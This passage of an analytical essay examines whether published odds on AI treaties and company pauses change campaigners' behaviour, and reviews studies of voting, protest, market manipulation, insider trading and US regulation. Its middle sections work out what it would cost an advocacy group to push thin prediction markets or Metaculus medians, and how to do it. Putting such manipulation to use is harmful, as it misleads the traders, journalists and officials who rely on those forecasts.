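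Close polls brought out Swiss voters but not American ones. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that this is because the American experiments failed to create a lasting difference in beliefs between voters shown a close poll and those shown a one-sided one. Voters shown a one-sided poll could still hear from television or friends that the race was close, so by election day both groups might have believed the same thing. Gerber and colleagues had tried to rule this out by checking whether voters' intentions to vote changed immediately after they saw a poll, and found no change. But stated intentions are a poor measure of turnout, since most people say they will vote whatever they have just read.

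Another difference is that the Swiss polls were public. When a newspaper reports a close poll, people talk about it and may urge their friends to vote. A postcard to a single household has no such effect. Gerber and colleagues raise this as an objection to the Swiss study, because the extra turnout might not come from each voter's own calculation. The objection hardly matters for a forecasting website, since its numbers are also public and any reaction to them counts as a change in behaviour, including one that spreads through conversation.

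The two sets of results also differ less than they seem to, because an effect of about one point among people who notice a poll would fit both.

### When the forecast is a probability

Metaculus and Kalshi publish probabilities, whereas polls report vote shares. Westwood and colleagues used a voting game to test how probabilities affect behaviour. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to one of two teams. In each of five rounds, players saw their team's projected vote share and its probability of winning, then decided whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

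Players voted less often the further the win probability was from 50%. Voting was 3.4 percentage points lower at 30% or 70% than at 50%, and 6.9 points lower at 10% or 90%. The projected vote share had no detectable effect. The researchers found no difference between players on the favoured team and those on the other team, so a likely win and a likely loss seem to have discouraged voting about equally.

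This pattern fits both worries about treaty forecasts, that low odds cause despair and that high odds cause complacency. If campaigners reacted like these players, raising a treaty's published odds from 4% to 40% would increase the share of campaigners taking part by about six percentage points. In the earlier example, where ten groups each add six points to a treaty's chances, this extra participation would add less than four points, and six points per group was a generous assumption.

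The study caused an argument, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, thought the paper should not have been published because it found that forecasts leave people underconfident instead of overconfident. Gelman said he saw no evidence for Silver's claim, but people who saw an 87% chance of winning reported a 70% chance, which is some evidence for it. The same people also expected a landslide, so they were underconfident about who would win and overconfident about the margin. We cannot tell from the survey which of these beliefs affects turnout.

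Another critic, Oleg Urminsky, had run similar studies with Lucy Shen and found no significant effect of forecasts on whether people intended to vote, even after combining four studies with 854 participants. A defender of the voting game replied that it is easy to say you will vote. In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, 93% of people said they would, which left little room for a forecast to make a difference, whereas players in the game had to pay to vote. Gelman was wary of large claims about small influences on voters, but thought Urminsky and Shen's results were too noisy to settle the question. He said "I just don't know" when it came to whether forecasts could swing an election.

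The game leaves out team loyalty, civic duty and the worry that friends will find out who stayed at home. These motives keep many people voting when the result is obvious, and they keep volunteers such as David Gould campaigning for a treaty they consider unlikely. A sense of duty should make real campaigners less sensitive to odds than the players were.

In real elections, turnout drops most when the result is almost certain. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls from mainland France came out. An exit poll leaves much less doubt than a forecast made weeks ahead. The closest equivalent for a treaty might be a report that one of the two governments had already refused to sign.

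People report reacting to election forecasts in opposite ways. When Yang and colleagues asked participants whether the forecasts affected their plans, 9% said that seeing their candidate ahead might discourage them from voting, and 7% said it might encourage them. If their candidate was behind, 6% mentioned discouragement and 9% encouragement. Nearly three in ten said that they would vote regardless or decide for other reasons. Opposite reactions can cancel out, so the average effect may be small even if some people are affected more strongly.

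The design of a forecast graphic may also affect whether people intend to vote. In the same study, when a Republican was the favourite, people who saw two shaded bars showing each candidate's likely range of votes said they were more likely to vote than people who saw a single cluster of dots, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Yang and colleagues asked about these intentions only after showing a forecast, so their study can compare the designs with each other but not with seeing no forecast.

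They also surveyed 134 voters who had used forecasting websites in earlier elections. Few thought a forecast had changed their own vote, but 63% thought forecasts affected other people's votes. People who complain that pessimism discourages AI campaigners are also mostly talking about others, so they may overstate the problem in the same way.

### Protesters, canvassers and climate donors

Voting takes little time, while a campaign for a treaty can take years, so studies of activists are more relevant in that respect than studies of voters. But the activist studies test the effect of telling people what others are doing or thinking, whereas a forecast gives the chance of success.

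*Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2017), later published as *Protests as Strategic Games*, reports an experiment in Hong Kong's democracy movement. The researchers asked people whether they planned to join a coming protest and how many others they expected to take part, and paid them for accurate guesses. The day before the protest, they told a randomly chosen group the truth about others' plans and asked everyone to guess again. They could then compare changes in people's beliefs with who went to the protest.

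People who learned that more of the others planned to protest became less likely to protest, and people who learned that fewer planned to became more likely. Their efforts were therefore strategic substitutes, whereas many theories of protest assume the reverse because a larger crowd is safer and more likely to succeed.

In *Political Activists as Free Riders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues worked with a large European party and told some of its canvassers how much the others intended to canvass. Those who learned that the others would do more than they had thought planned to do less themselves, and they made fewer visits, as recorded by the party's canvassing app.

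Climate research suggests the opposite. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues found that Americans greatly underestimate how many of their fellow citizens try to fight global warming or think people should. Correcting this mistake made people willing to give more money to a climate charity.

These results can be reconciled. The protesters and canvassers learned how much help a particular event would get, and some concluded that their own help wasn't needed. The climate donors learned that others shared a goal or were working towards it, which may have made them feel they should do the same. Climate change also needs far more effort than anyone is making, so it was not like a single march or round of canvassing that others could complete without them.

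A rise in a treaty's published odds from 15% to 40% could mean that other campaigners are working hard, that the public has come to support the treaty, or that the two governments have begun to talk. The Hong Kong result suggests that campaigners would do less if they took the rise as a sign of other people's work, while the climate result suggests they would do more if they took it as a sign of public support. A newspaper's explanation of the rise could therefore affect whether campaigners do more or less.

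Changes in effort may also outlast the forecast that caused them. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) reports another Hong Kong experiment, in which a randomly assigned incentive got university students to attend a protest. Those students were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. If campaigning for AI treaties works the same way, a volunteer who skips a first meeting because of a low forecast may still be absent after the forecast improves.

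### A small experiment on AI

Experiments on AI treaties are much rarer. In one, a researcher asked 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong to estimate the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next hundred years. About half first read a crisis scenario in which they were the US president. Their advisers reported that a Chinese AI was rapidly improving itself and that China would soon give it control of the Chinese military. The advisers considered this a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, which the participants had to decide whether to order.

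| Event within 100 years | Average estimate without the scenario | Average estimate after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

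Reading a crisis scenario made people more optimistic about cooperation, even though 38% of them ordered the strike. Perhaps readers concluded that both countries would eventually become frightened enough to make a deal.

The size of the increase is very uncertain because each group had only about twenty people. The researcher calculated that results this strong would occur about 4% of the time if the scenario had no effect. But each person gave all four answers, and someone hopeful about inspections will probably be hopeful about a pause too. If the calculation treated the answers as independent, it overstated the evidence.

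The experiment tested what changes people's forecasts, but it didn't measure whether those changes led anyone to act. It suggests that people's estimates of a remote event can depend on what they have just been thinking about. If a dramatic news story had the same effect on a forecasting site's users, the published odds of a pause could rise by several points without any new evidence that either government was interested. Campaigners and journalists might then react to that rise.

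### From voters to officials and executives

Turnout affects elections directly, since each extra voter adds a vote, and a shift of a percentage point can decide a nearly even one. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated how different polls might have changed Swiss referendums. In their data, close polls mainly brought out supporters of the side that was behind. According to their simulations, several votes on subjects such as immigration, pensions and corporate tax would have gone the other way if the last poll had been closer or less close. This result depends on the assumption that voters would have reacted in the same way in every referendum.

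A treaty between the United States and China depends on a few officials, and a company pause depends on a few executives. Neither is decided by a popular vote. If 1% more campaigners take part, they may write more letters and hold more meetings, but they have no narrow margin to overcome. A small average effect on thousands of volunteers would therefore probably make no difference, though a similar effect on one decisive person could matter a great deal.

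The voter studies are weak evidence of how chief executives and large funders react to published odds. Voters might ignore how close an election is partly because a single vote almost never decides it. A chief executive, however, can pause a training run, and a large foundation can keep a campaign funded by itself. P in the voting formula, the chance that one's own action decides the outcome, is much larger for them, so they have more reason to care whether success is possible. They also have fewer fixed loyalties. American elections are stable because most voters support the same party every time, and hardly anyone has a comparable lifelong attachment to an AI treaty.

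Powerful people often have better information than a forecasting website does. Swiss referendums offer a comparison, because Switzerland had no widely published national polls before 1998 and voters could judge how close a vote was only from the people around them. In towns that usually voted like the rest of the country, this worked fairly well, and turnout was somewhat higher when the national result was close. In towns that usually voted differently, turnout was unrelated to closeness. Once national polls appeared, turnout in those towns began to rise with closeness too, and the difference between the two kinds of town almost disappeared.

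The polls had the most effect where people could learn least about the country as a whole from their own surroundings. By the same reasoning, treaty forecasts should have the most influence on small donors, volunteers and local politicians, who know nothing of what happens in private talks. A negotiator who has just left a meeting with the other side has little to learn from Metaculus. Heads of AI companies know their own plans but may know much less about their rivals', so they could learn something from a forecast of a rival's pause.

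Political organisations may respond to odds even when individual voters do not. Gerber and colleagues cite research showing that close races attract more campaign spending, candidate visits and news coverage. They estimate that voters' perceptions explain at most 13% of the link between closeness and turnout in actual elections. Much of the rest may come from parties and campaigns spending money where they expect it to affect the result. The extra advertising after close Swiss polls is a small example of this.

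Foundations and advocacy groups make the same kind of decision when they choose between a treaty campaign and something else. This considerably weakens the sceptical argument, which relies on studies of individual voters. Even if forecasts hardly affect volunteers, a funder that compares causes by their chance of success might move its whole grant. But funders may rely on their own contacts and research instead, and there is hardly any evidence on how much weight they give published odds.

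### An experiment that would test the question directly

Researchers could begin with people who have already given money or time to AI causes. Everyone would receive the same accurate briefing on a possible treaty. Participants would then be randomly assigned to see no forecast, a real forecast from a site that gives low odds, or one from a site that gives higher odds. Gerber and colleagues used real polls this way, which let them change beliefs without lying. The two forecasts would need to cover the same kind of treaty and the same deadline, or participants might react to differences in those rather than in the odds.

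Within each group, half the participants would also learn how many organisations were already working on the treaty and how much money those organisations had. This would help to separate two reactions to a forecast. If people give less after a high forecast only when they also learn that the campaign is well funded, they are probably free-riding. If they give less after a low forecast whatever they learn about other campaigners, they are probably discouraged.

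Participants would estimate the treaty's chances before the briefing, immediately afterwards and a month later. The last estimate would show whether the groups' beliefs still differed, which would address the objection to the American voting experiments. To measure effort, the researchers could give each person $100 to divide between a treaty campaign, technical safety research and themselves. They should also track actual donations and volunteering for a year, because the Hong Kong students' habits lasted that long.

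Such a study would need about 3,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. This assumes that half the people who see no forecast give something to the treaty campaign, and that a forecast changes this share by 3.4 percentage points, the same size of change that odds of 30% or 70% produced in the voting game. The researchers could use fewer people if they recorded how much each person gave before and after the briefing, which removes some of the variation between more and less generous people.

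Professional grant-makers are far too few for this design, but each makes many decisions. A hundred grant-makers could each review twenty real proposals for work on AI policy, with published odds of success attached to a random half, which would produce 2,000 judgements. If the reviewers knew their scores would determine how a real fund spent its money, they would have a reason to take the task seriously.

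Campaigners could test whether forecasts influence officials. They already write to politicians' offices to ask for meetings, so they could include a current forecast in a random half of the letters and compare how many offices in each half agree. This would measure officials' behaviour, although agreeing to a meeting is a much smaller commitment than supporting a treaty.

None of these tests would measure the effect of a forecast that everyone sees at once. To measure it, a forecasting site could send its treaty odds to subscribers and journalists on randomly chosen days, and campaign groups could count donations and new volunteers each day. If donations rose or fell in the days after the odds went out, the forecast would be the likely cause.

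Researchers would still need to measure whether published odds change the outcome. They might study ordinary bills instead of treaties, since legislatures consider thousands of bills. A forecasting site could publish its odds for a random half of them, then compare how many passed in each half. But if publication raised the share that passed from 20% to 22%, researchers would need more than 6,000 bills in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

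## Whether advocacy groups could gain by moving thin markets

A campaign that believes published odds affect its supporters could try to change the odds. On a prediction market, it can do this just by trading. Buying Yes contracts on an AI treaty raises their price, and buying No contracts lowers it. A campaign with discouraged supporters would want a higher price, while one whose supporters think the treaty will happen without their help would want a lower one. Either campaign gains if the change in people's behaviour is worth more to it than the trade costs.

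Nobody appears to have documented an AI advocacy group trying to move a thin market. The evidence comes from election betting, where parties and their supporters have been accused since the nineteenth century of moving prices, and from researchers who have moved prices to see how long the change lasts.

### How little money is in these markets

In May 2026, Polymarket opened a contract on whether the Trump administration would announce a channel for talks with China about AI safety by 22 May. After about three hours, seven traders had put in a total of $72, according to Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades. More money may have arrived in the remaining nine days, but early on a single small trade could move the price sharply. Two people traded 20 contracts, putting up about $20 in all, and the price of Yes fell from 62 cents to 38, lowering the apparent chance of an announcement by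 24 points.

A contract on AI legislation attracted more interest. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows that 597 people had traded $96,465 on it by June 2026, and that it had $13,492 of liquidity, the money available in orders waiting for someone to accept them. Moving the price by a few cents would use up only the orders closest to the current price, so it would cost less than $13,492, perhaps much less. The contract covers far more than a pause. It would pay out if a law banned certain AI models, but also if a law only stopped companies from using AI to deal with customers.

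The Kalshi contract on company pauses was thinner still, with $4 of trading on one day in June. Presidential election contracts are much more expensive to move. *When Predictions Become News* used the orders waiting on Kalshi's 2028 contract to calculate that raising JD Vance's price from 30 to 33 cents would take a little more than $30,000, and other traders would probably push it back down. Kalshi's contract on the 2028 Senate race in Ohio, however, had so few orders that a large move would have been cheap.

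### What a push would cost

On Kalshi, the cost of moving a price depends on which orders happen to be waiting. Some other markets use an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade and raises its price as people buy. The economist Robin Hanson designed a logarithmic version, which makes the cost easy to calculate and gives a rough idea of what a campaign would spend in a thin market. A number called b sets the market's depth. Raising the price from p to q costs

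b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose b is $1,000 and a campaign raises the price of an AI pause from 5% to 20%. The campaign spends 1,000 × ln(0.95/0.80), or about $172, on roughly 1,558 contracts that each pay $1 if there is a pause. If the true chance is 5%, those contracts are worth about $78 on average, so the campaign expects to lose $94. It will lose the whole $172 if no pause happens and gain nearly $1,400 if one does.

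| Price change | Money needed | Expected loss if the original price was right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | $54 | $17 |
| 5% to 20% | $172 | $94 |
| 13% to 40% | $372 | $177 |
| 40% to 20% | $693 | $105 |

The last row is for a campaign that wants to alarm complacent supporters. This campaign needs more cash because it has to buy No contracts at 60 cents or more, but it gets $981 back if the treaty fails.

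All these amounts are proportional to b. When b is $1,000, raising a price from 30 to 33 cents costs $44. For the same move to cost $30,000, as it would have in Vance's market, b would have to be about $685,000.

The campaign might not expect to lose money. In the example, it pays an average of 11 cents per contract, so campaigners who think a pause is more than 11% likely expect to make a profit. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether they were betting on their own opinion or manipulating the price, which means trading to change the displayed price for reasons other than profit on the contract.

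The expected loss of $94 is also the most that other traders, taken together, can expect to earn by pushing the price back to 5%. Few professionals would study the contract's rules and tie up money until the deadline for a share of that, which helps explain why a thin market can stay wrong. If someone did correct the price every week, the campaign could reverse the correction each time for a year at an expected loss of about $4,900, though it would need nearly $9,000 in cash.

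### What the campaign would get for its money

A higher price helps a campaign only if supporters see it and do more as a result. Let N be the number of supporters who see it, r the increase in the share of them who take part, and v the value to the campaign of each extra participant. Raising the price is worthwhile if N × r × v is greater than the expected loss.

Results from the voting game run by Westwood and colleagues imply that moving the odds from 5% to 20% would raise participation by about 2.6 percentage points. If supporters of a pause reacted the same way, and each extra volunteer were worth $50, the campaign would break even once 72 supporters had seen the new price.

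That is a small audience, but a contract with seven traders may not have even 72 readers. Markets with many readers tend to be expensive to move, so a campaign would do best with a thin contract that somebody else publicised. For example, 24/7 Wall St. put Polymarket's 40% chance of an Anthropic pause on its homepage without telling readers how much money had produced that figure. But opponents read the same page, and a higher price might mobilise them too.

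Metaculus, which publishes the main treaty forecast, isn't a market, so a campaign would have to recruit forecasters instead of spending money. By mid-2025, 85 people had forecast whether a leading AI company would announce a pause that year. Their median was 2.5%, and about a quarter of them said 5% or more. If 42 supporters had signed up and entered 50%, the median would have doubled to 5%. Fewer might have been enough, because the site bases its community prediction on recent forecasts. The supporters would have risked only their accuracy scores, though many new forecasters suddenly giving the same number would have looked suspicious.

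### Experiments with paid manipulators

If a campaign pushes a price too high, other traders can profit by selling, which should bring it back down. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested this by paying some traders in a laboratory market a bonus for higher prices. The other traders knew which way the bonus would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. A campaign for a pause would probably fail too if everyone knew that its supporters were buying Yes.

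A year later, Oprea and colleagues added observers, who watched the market and guessed whether a contract would turn out to be worth 100 units or nothing. Manipulators earned more if the observers guessed a particular answer, but they did not make the prices or the guesses less accurate. Both experiments had several manipulators at once, and each paid for their own losing trades, so each would have preferred the others to do the manipulating. AI campaign groups could have the same free-rider problem, since a higher price would help all of them while only the group that traded would lose money.

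*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an experiment that gave manipulators a much better chance. It used contracts like those in the 2007 experiment, and each of eight traders got a private clue that was right two times out of three. In most rounds of one session, there was also a single manipulator, who knew the answer and held a third of all the money. Manipulators were paid only according to how badly a group of forecasters watching the market did, so they didn't care about trading losses.

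In two sessions without manipulators, average prices followed the combined evidence from the clues fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so the price was useless, but forecasters with no previous experience still followed it. The unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative, and someone who studied those instead of the latest trades could have done better.

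Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour manipulators and ran only one session with them, so the exact correlation means little. But their manipulators resemble a campaign, because a group funded by donations can treat its trading losses as an advertising cost and could easily supply a third of the money in a contract with a few thousand dollars at stake.

### Attempts to move election odds

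The closest known parallel to an AI campaign buying contracts is an email sent before Berlin's 1999 state election. In it, the local headquarters of the Free Democratic Party (FDP) told members that the newspaper Tagesspiegel was publishing prices from an online political market every day, and warned that many citizens took these prices for opinion polls. The market price implied that the FDP would win 4.23% of the vote, below the 5% it needed to enter the state parliament. The headquarters asked members to buy FDP contracts so that the price would rise in the last days of the campaign.

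The party seems to have worried that supporters who expected it to miss the threshold might vote for someone else. According to Deck and colleagues, a 2004 study found that the price moved, but not for long. Nobody knows whether the attempt won any votes.

The effects of other attempts faded even faster. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) uses a record of every trade on the betting site TradeSports during part of the 2004 US presidential campaign. On 15 October, a single trader's sales drove George W. Bush's price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Three minutes after the sales ended, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A 13-point fall in September had taken about 45 minutes to disappear.

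If the October trader had bought the contracts back immediately, they would have lost over a tenth of the roughly $20,000 they had put in. But the sales were widely covered in the press, including in The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf therefore thought the attack could count as a success if its purpose was publicity. A blogger accused the sellers of trying to help Bush's opponent, John Kerry, but the motive remains unproven.

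Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting around Wall Street from 1880 to 1944, which was far from a thin market. In 1916, gamblers staked $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and each side accused the other of placing bets, or inventing them, to make its candidate look stronger. When prices jumped after such bets, they returned to near their old level within days. For the 2000 election, Rhode and Strumpf made random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university betting site. Those trades made up about 2% of the money traded, and their effect on prices usually vanished within hours.

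On the morning of 23 October 2012, someone placed a large order for Mitt Romney contracts on the betting site InTrade. Their price rose from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, which made the presidential race look almost tied, and then quickly fell back. *When Predictions Become News* reports that the media barely noticed and that nobody has confirmed who the trader was.

A huge bet need not be an attempt at manipulation. In 2024, a French trader used Polymarket to bet about $45 million on Donald Trump, temporarily raising Trump's odds. The trader had paid for private polls and seems simply to have thought that Trump would win, although the Wall Street Journal reported suspicions that bets on Trump were an influence campaign.

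Presidential election markets are a poor guide to AI contracts. Thousands of people watch the election odds and correct mistakes in them as new polls come out, whereas a contract on an AI pause may go a whole day with almost no trading.

### A test on 817 small markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report an experiment much more relevant to thin markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 questions on Manifold, many of them about AI. They raised the price by five percentage points in one randomly chosen group, lowered it by five in another, and left the rest alone. Each price change used play money that would have cost no more than $2 to buy.

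| Time since the trades | Average gap between raised and lowered prices | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | None |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders undid part of the change, but more than half of it remained two months later. If the campaign's push from 5% to 20% faded at the same rate, the price would be about 16% after a week and 13% after two months.

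Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which people learn from the price. A trader who is unsure about an event may see the price rise and conclude that somebody else knows something. The more traders rely on the price, the less they trade against the change. In a simulation, 11 traders who ignored the price and kept their own opinions reversed only about 40% of the change, because they had limited money and disagreed about the right price. When traders believed the price completely, they reversed none of it.

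Questions about AI treaties seem easy to manipulate this way, since traders have little other evidence to go on. But a published forecast elsewhere may help them correct the price. On questions that also appeared on Metaculus, traders undid 47% of the push in a week, compared with 23% on other questions, although this difference could be due to chance. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on company pauses would have had any such protection. Traders also undid more of the push in markets with an above-average number of traders, about a third in a week compared with about a sixth in other markets.

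Rasooly and Rozzi also found the effect in markets with real money. Starting in December 2024, they repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency people could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by four points, which cost $15.72 on average and never more than $175. Traders again reversed much of the change, but prices in the raised group stayed above those in the lowered group for the week or so that the researchers tracked them.

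These results may not apply to a 15-point jump. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of their trades lasted partly because a five-point change looked plausible, whereas a larger one might have made traders suspicious. They also left out most markets priced near 0% or 100%, where many forecasts of AI pauses have been. They excluded questions that would resolve after 2025 because very long-run markets are less typical of other platforms, but they noted that such markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. A campaign could therefore find it easier to move a market on a treaty by 2040 than one on a pause this year.

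### When one trader has most of the money

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a much richer trader with a mistaken view of the result. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error in the price.

They also derived the error in the settled price, which equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the error in the whale's own estimate. Suppose an AI pause has a 5% chance and a campaign with 30% of the money trades as if the chance were 20%. The price will settle 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points too high, at 9.5%. A campaign with 40% of the money would have to trade as if the chance were 42.5% to hold the price at 20%.

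An advocacy group would need $2,000 to hold 40% of the money in a contract where everyone else has $3,000 to spend, while the same share of a presidential market could be hundreds of millions of dollars. The group's share could shrink quickly if a badly wrong price attracted traders from other markets.

The simulated traders also kept receiving new information about public opinion, much as election traders get new polls. When they paid some attention to the market price as well, it recovered from the whale's trades at about the usual speed. When they relied on the price alone, it recovered more slowly and swung up and down. Traders in a treaty contract get no weekly poll of the two governments, so they probably rely on the price more than election traders do.

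The experiments and the historical cases are compatible, because prices recover in minutes when a market has many informed traders with money to spend, and may take months when it has few. Most published AI contracts have few such traders, so a campaign could probably keep a contract's price several points too high for weeks. It is much less certain that enough people would see the price for the campaign to benefit.

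### The cost of being suspected

A campaign that moves a price may also make people stop trusting that price. Choo and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, had people play managers who could base decisions on market prices. When the market contained manipulators, the managers underused the information in the prices. They also made worse decisions when they suspected manipulation but there was none.

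Suppose a campaign raises the market probability of a treaty from 5% to 20%, and a journalist finds out. Supporters would have a reason to dismiss the 20%, but they might also dismiss an unmanipulated 40% two years later, after the United States and China had begun serious talks. Officials who used the forecasts would also lose a source of information.

Discovery would be especially damaging for groups that ask the public to trust their warnings about AI. Opponents already accuse Anthropic of exaggerating risks for commercial advantage, and a rigged market would give them an easy example. Opponents could also allege manipulation without proof. *When Predictions Become News* describes a hypothetical fight between rival parties over an unexplained jump in a candidate's price. If the price of an AI pause jumped shortly before a vote in Congress, pause campaigners would be obvious suspects whether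 or not they had traded.

A campaign could avoid being accused of secrecy by announcing its trades. But readers would then discount the new price, as the traders in the 2006 experiment did, and the campaign would have spent its money without persuading them.

### Changing the outcome

Someone with a large enough bet could also change the event itself, which is called outcome manipulation. This is hard in a national election because no trader controls millions of votes, but a few executives can pause a company's training run, and one of them could in principle buy Yes contracts first.

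For now, an executive is very unlikely to halt a major training run to profit from Kalshi's pause contract, because so little money is traded on it. The temptation would grow if such contracts became as popular as election betting. Under rules as loose as Kalshi's, a one-day halt to some minor training might be enough to count as a pause.

An employee who only knows about a pause has a better opportunity, because trading on that knowledge doesn't require influence over the company. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause only after it had happened. If Kalshi's price was still 13 cents during those two weeks, anyone who knew about the pause could have bought contracts that would pay more than seven times their cost, provided the exchange counted the pause as a Yes.

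Kalshi bars two groups from trading this contract, under rules that Solflare reproduces. The first is people who hold material non-public information, meaning confidential facts that would affect the price. This would include an OpenAI manager who knew about the pause, and presumably a campaigner who had heard about it from that manager. The second is employees of the "Source Agencies", the organisations whose reports Kalshi uses to decide the result. For this contract that means The New York Times, whose journalists could affect the outcome by describing a delay as a pause.

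The bans do not mention AI companies' employees as a group. An engineer with no inside knowledge could therefore trade without breaking either ban, though their employer or Kalshi's general rules might forbid it. The exchange would also struggle to prove what a particular trader knew.

### Did Anthropic's delay count?

Even someone who knew a company's plans might not know how Kalshi would interpret them. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run until at least January, citing security and alignment. The delay therefore covered the last month of Kalshi's contract.

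A trader with Yes contracts could point out that Anthropic was holding back a training run for a safety reason. Smaller experiments continued, but the contract requires only a pause in "any" training or development. A trader with No contracts could reply that Anthropic could not pause a run it had not started.

The argument for Yes seems stronger, because a model's development starts well before its pretraining, and Anthropic had interrupted that development. But the result could depend on how The New York Times described the delay. How Kalshi treated the delay is unconfirmed. Kalshi may not have needed to decide, since that summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted training that was already under way, which fits the wording better.

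This vagueness gives campaigners an easy way to affect the outcome. They could ask a company that was delaying a model anyway to call the delay a safety pause. The odds would rise even though the company was developing AI no more carefully than before.

### The return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a government decision created a similar opportunity for insiders. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it three days later on the US government's orders. Polymarket soon listed contracts on whether American customers would regain access by various dates. Only a few people at Anthropic and in the government could have known in advance whether they would.

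These contracts were thin too. Struct's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 26* lists 51 traders and about $4,000 in trades. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* covers a separate contract, which was priced at 41 cents and had about $40 of trading in a day and $5,800 in waiting orders. Orrery, which tracks Polymarket prices, warned that small orders could move the price and that readers should treat it as "a soft estimate".

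A contract with a slightly later deadline then jumped by almost 75 points in a day. Orrery showed it at 99 cents on the afternoon of 1 July, so it had been at about 24 cents a day earlier. Someone who bought 1,000 contracts at 24 cents would have paid $240 and received $1,000.

The jump is not evidence of insider trading, because Anthropic restored the model on 1 July and a price should go to nearly 100% once the answer is public. Suspicion would be more reasonable if the price had climbed before any announcement, but the daily figures do not show whether it did. They do show that a well-informed person could have quadrupled their money, though few other traders were available to take the losing side.

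Bets on military action have raised stronger suspicions of insider trading. In August 2026, Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets about military action. The group identified the accounts from trading patterns, which don't prove that the account holders had inside information.

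Insiders usually move a price towards the truth, unlike a campaign that manipulates it. If an OpenAI employee had bought pause contracts in early August, the public would have had a more accurate forecast before the company said anything. But people who expect to lose to insiders may stop trading, which would make the market thinner and easier for a campaign to move.

### What US law allows

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates Kalshi and other US exchanges that list event contracts. The law it enforces bans price manipulation and fake trades in which one person is both buyer and seller. CFTC rules also ban trading on confidential information that a person has obtained or used dishonestly, such as by breaking a duty to an employer.

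The ban on manipulation applies less clearly to a campaign that openly buys contracts at the market price so that the public sees higher odds. *When Predictions Become News* urges regulators to say explicitly that distorting election prices to sway opinion or news coverage is illegal. It also proposes that political campaigns disclose their trades or stop making them, arguing that paying to move a price is a form of political spending. A rule for election campaigns would not automatically cover a charity that lobbies for an AI treaty.

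Exchanges can list most new contracts without asking permission, by certifying that the contracts follow the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. The CFTC can still intervene. In November 2026, it suspended Kalshi's contracts on what words President Trump would say, citing the risk of manipulation, EconoTimes' *Kalshi Pauses Trump Word Markets as CFTC Stays Listings* (2026) reports. Kalshi halted trading in them and has until 11 December to respond, according to DL News' *CFTC orders Kalshi to pause certain Trump speech contracts*.

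The same objection could apply to company pauses, since a chief executive can decide the result alone. But halting a training run costs far more than saying a particular word, so there is less reason to expect anyone to do it for a bet. A contract that counted any announcement of a pause, however short, would be closer to the Trump contracts.

On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on which event contracts are against the public interest. The rule covers contracts on terrorism, war, gaming and unlawful acts, and takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). A voluntary pause or an AI treaty does not obviously fall into any of these categories, so the rule will probably not affect contracts on either.

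A separate rule could make secret trading harder. From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities and report event contracts under the system used for futures (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Regulators would then find it easier to trace an advocacy group that traded under its staff's names. But Polymarket's public trading record identifies people only by a nickname or a string of characters, so a journalist who noticed a sudden rise in the odds of a treaty might never learn whose trades caused it. None of these trading rules would stop a group from asking its members to enter higher forecasts on Metaculus, which involves no trading.

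## Whether forecasters should treat governance questions as reflexive

Honest forecasters also have to decide what to publish if they think publishing their odds for an AI treaty will change its chances. A question is reflexive if its answer depends noticeably on the forecast. Forecasters could publish their best estimate, look for a number that will still be correct after people react to it, or give several numbers for different levels of campaigning. They could also keep the forecast private or skew it to help a cause.

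### The ordinary best estimate

If forecasters treat a question about a treaty like any other, readers know what the forecast means and can check it later. This is reasonable if forecasts barely affect events, and most experiments on voters found effects of only a few percentage points.

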